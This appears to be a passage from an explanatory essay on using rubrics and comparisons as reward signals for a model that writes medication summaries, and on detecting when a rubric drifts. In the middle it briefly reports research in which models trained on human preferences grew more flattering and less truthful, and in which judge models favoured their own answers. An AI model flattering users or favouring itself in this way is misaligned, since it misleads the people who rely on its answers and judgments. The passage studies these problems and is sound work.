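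Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that takes less compute. They have the model write answers with the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In their experiments, this measure correlated between 0.91 and 0.97 with the score the three leading models gave using the rubric, and it peaked at about the same point in training as that score.

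This signal can't detect a missing criterion, though, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until the end, yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Someone has to judge the outputs without the rubric to discover that it no longer covers what matters.

The hospital should plan another interview whenever it changes the model, the instructions for writing summaries, or the patients the summaries are for. It should also watch for signs in the outputs, such as summaries much longer than any the pharmacist saw, or so many top scores that the rubric no longer separates good from bad. The pharmacist can also judge 20 new summaries a month as acceptable or not, without seeing the rubric's results. If the rubric used to match 80% of her judgments, a match on 12 or fewer of the 20 is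 a good reason to interview her again, because that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the match rate were still 80%.

A sample of 20 will often miss a smaller decline. If agreement had dropped to 70%, the rubric would still match 13 or more of the 20 verdicts in 77% of months. Combining samples from several months makes a smaller decline easier to detect, but it will be noticed later.

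The second interview should focus on the new disagreements and on features that weren't in the old pile. Reading the new model's summaries every day may have lowered her standards, so the hospital should also have her regrade some summaries from the first interview.

### What comparisons share with interviews

Collecting comparisons without an interview has most of the same faults. If side effects never vary between the summaries she compares, a reward model learns nothing about them. If she can't check the figures, it learns to score neat layouts higher. The comparisons also go out of date as the outputs change.

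People also reward agreement when they simply compare answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Comparisons can have blind spots too. Pombal and colleagues found that judge models showed much more self-preference when they compared two answers than when they marked rubric items. Faults in comparison data can also be hard to notice. In Wu's experiments, wrong labels hardly lowered a reward model's ranking accuracy but greatly reduced how much it helped in choosing good responses.

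Comparisons are safer than rubrics in one respect, because they can capture criteria a person never states. If some of the summaries had omitted side effects, the pharmacist would have rejected them even if she never said why, and a reward model could have learned from those rejections. A rubric leaves out whatever she doesn't say, unless someone checks it against her verdicts.

The advantage of an interview is that the pharmacist's head of department can read the resulting rubric and ask why it doesn't mention side effects. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, present this transparency as one of the main reasons to replace a single score with explicit criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort nearly 13,000 items by what each one rewards because the items were written as sentences.

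The same readability can lead people to trust a rubric more than they should. "Accuracy: 50%" makes it look as if someone checks the facts, even if the judge model never sees the trial report. People also tend to judge a list by the items on it, and sensible items don't help them notice what is missing. The experts who used Attune usually checked its criteria once near the start and rarely again. Few people would think they understood a reward model after looking at its parameters, so they might ask for a test sooner.

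A good record can increase this trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human advisers. The participants were taking advice rather than relying on a rubric, so the result applies here only by analogy. Still, a hospital whose rubric has worked for six months might well stop checking just as a new model starts making new mistakes.

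One defence is to publish evidence beside each item. The hospital can insert known faults into some summaries, mix these with the others and count how many the judge model catches. The pharmacist's rubric might then look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Who raised it | What the judge compares it with | Inserted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose | The pharmacist | The trial report | 20 of 20 |
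| Names every serious side effect | Her head of department | The trial report | 16 of 20 |
| Cites its sources | The interviewer | The summary alone | 20 of 20 |
| Reassures the patient | The pharmacist | The summary alone | Not tested |

A reader can now see that the rubric has not been shown to catch a frightening summary, and that the judge misses one in five omitted side effects. The table can still make the judge look more reliable than it is. A judge that caught all 20 wrong doses could still miss as many as 14% of them in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. The inserted errors may also be easier to find than those a model makes. To find faults that nobody thought of inserting, the hospital has to give a pharmacist a random sample of approved summaries and enough time to compare each one with the trial report.
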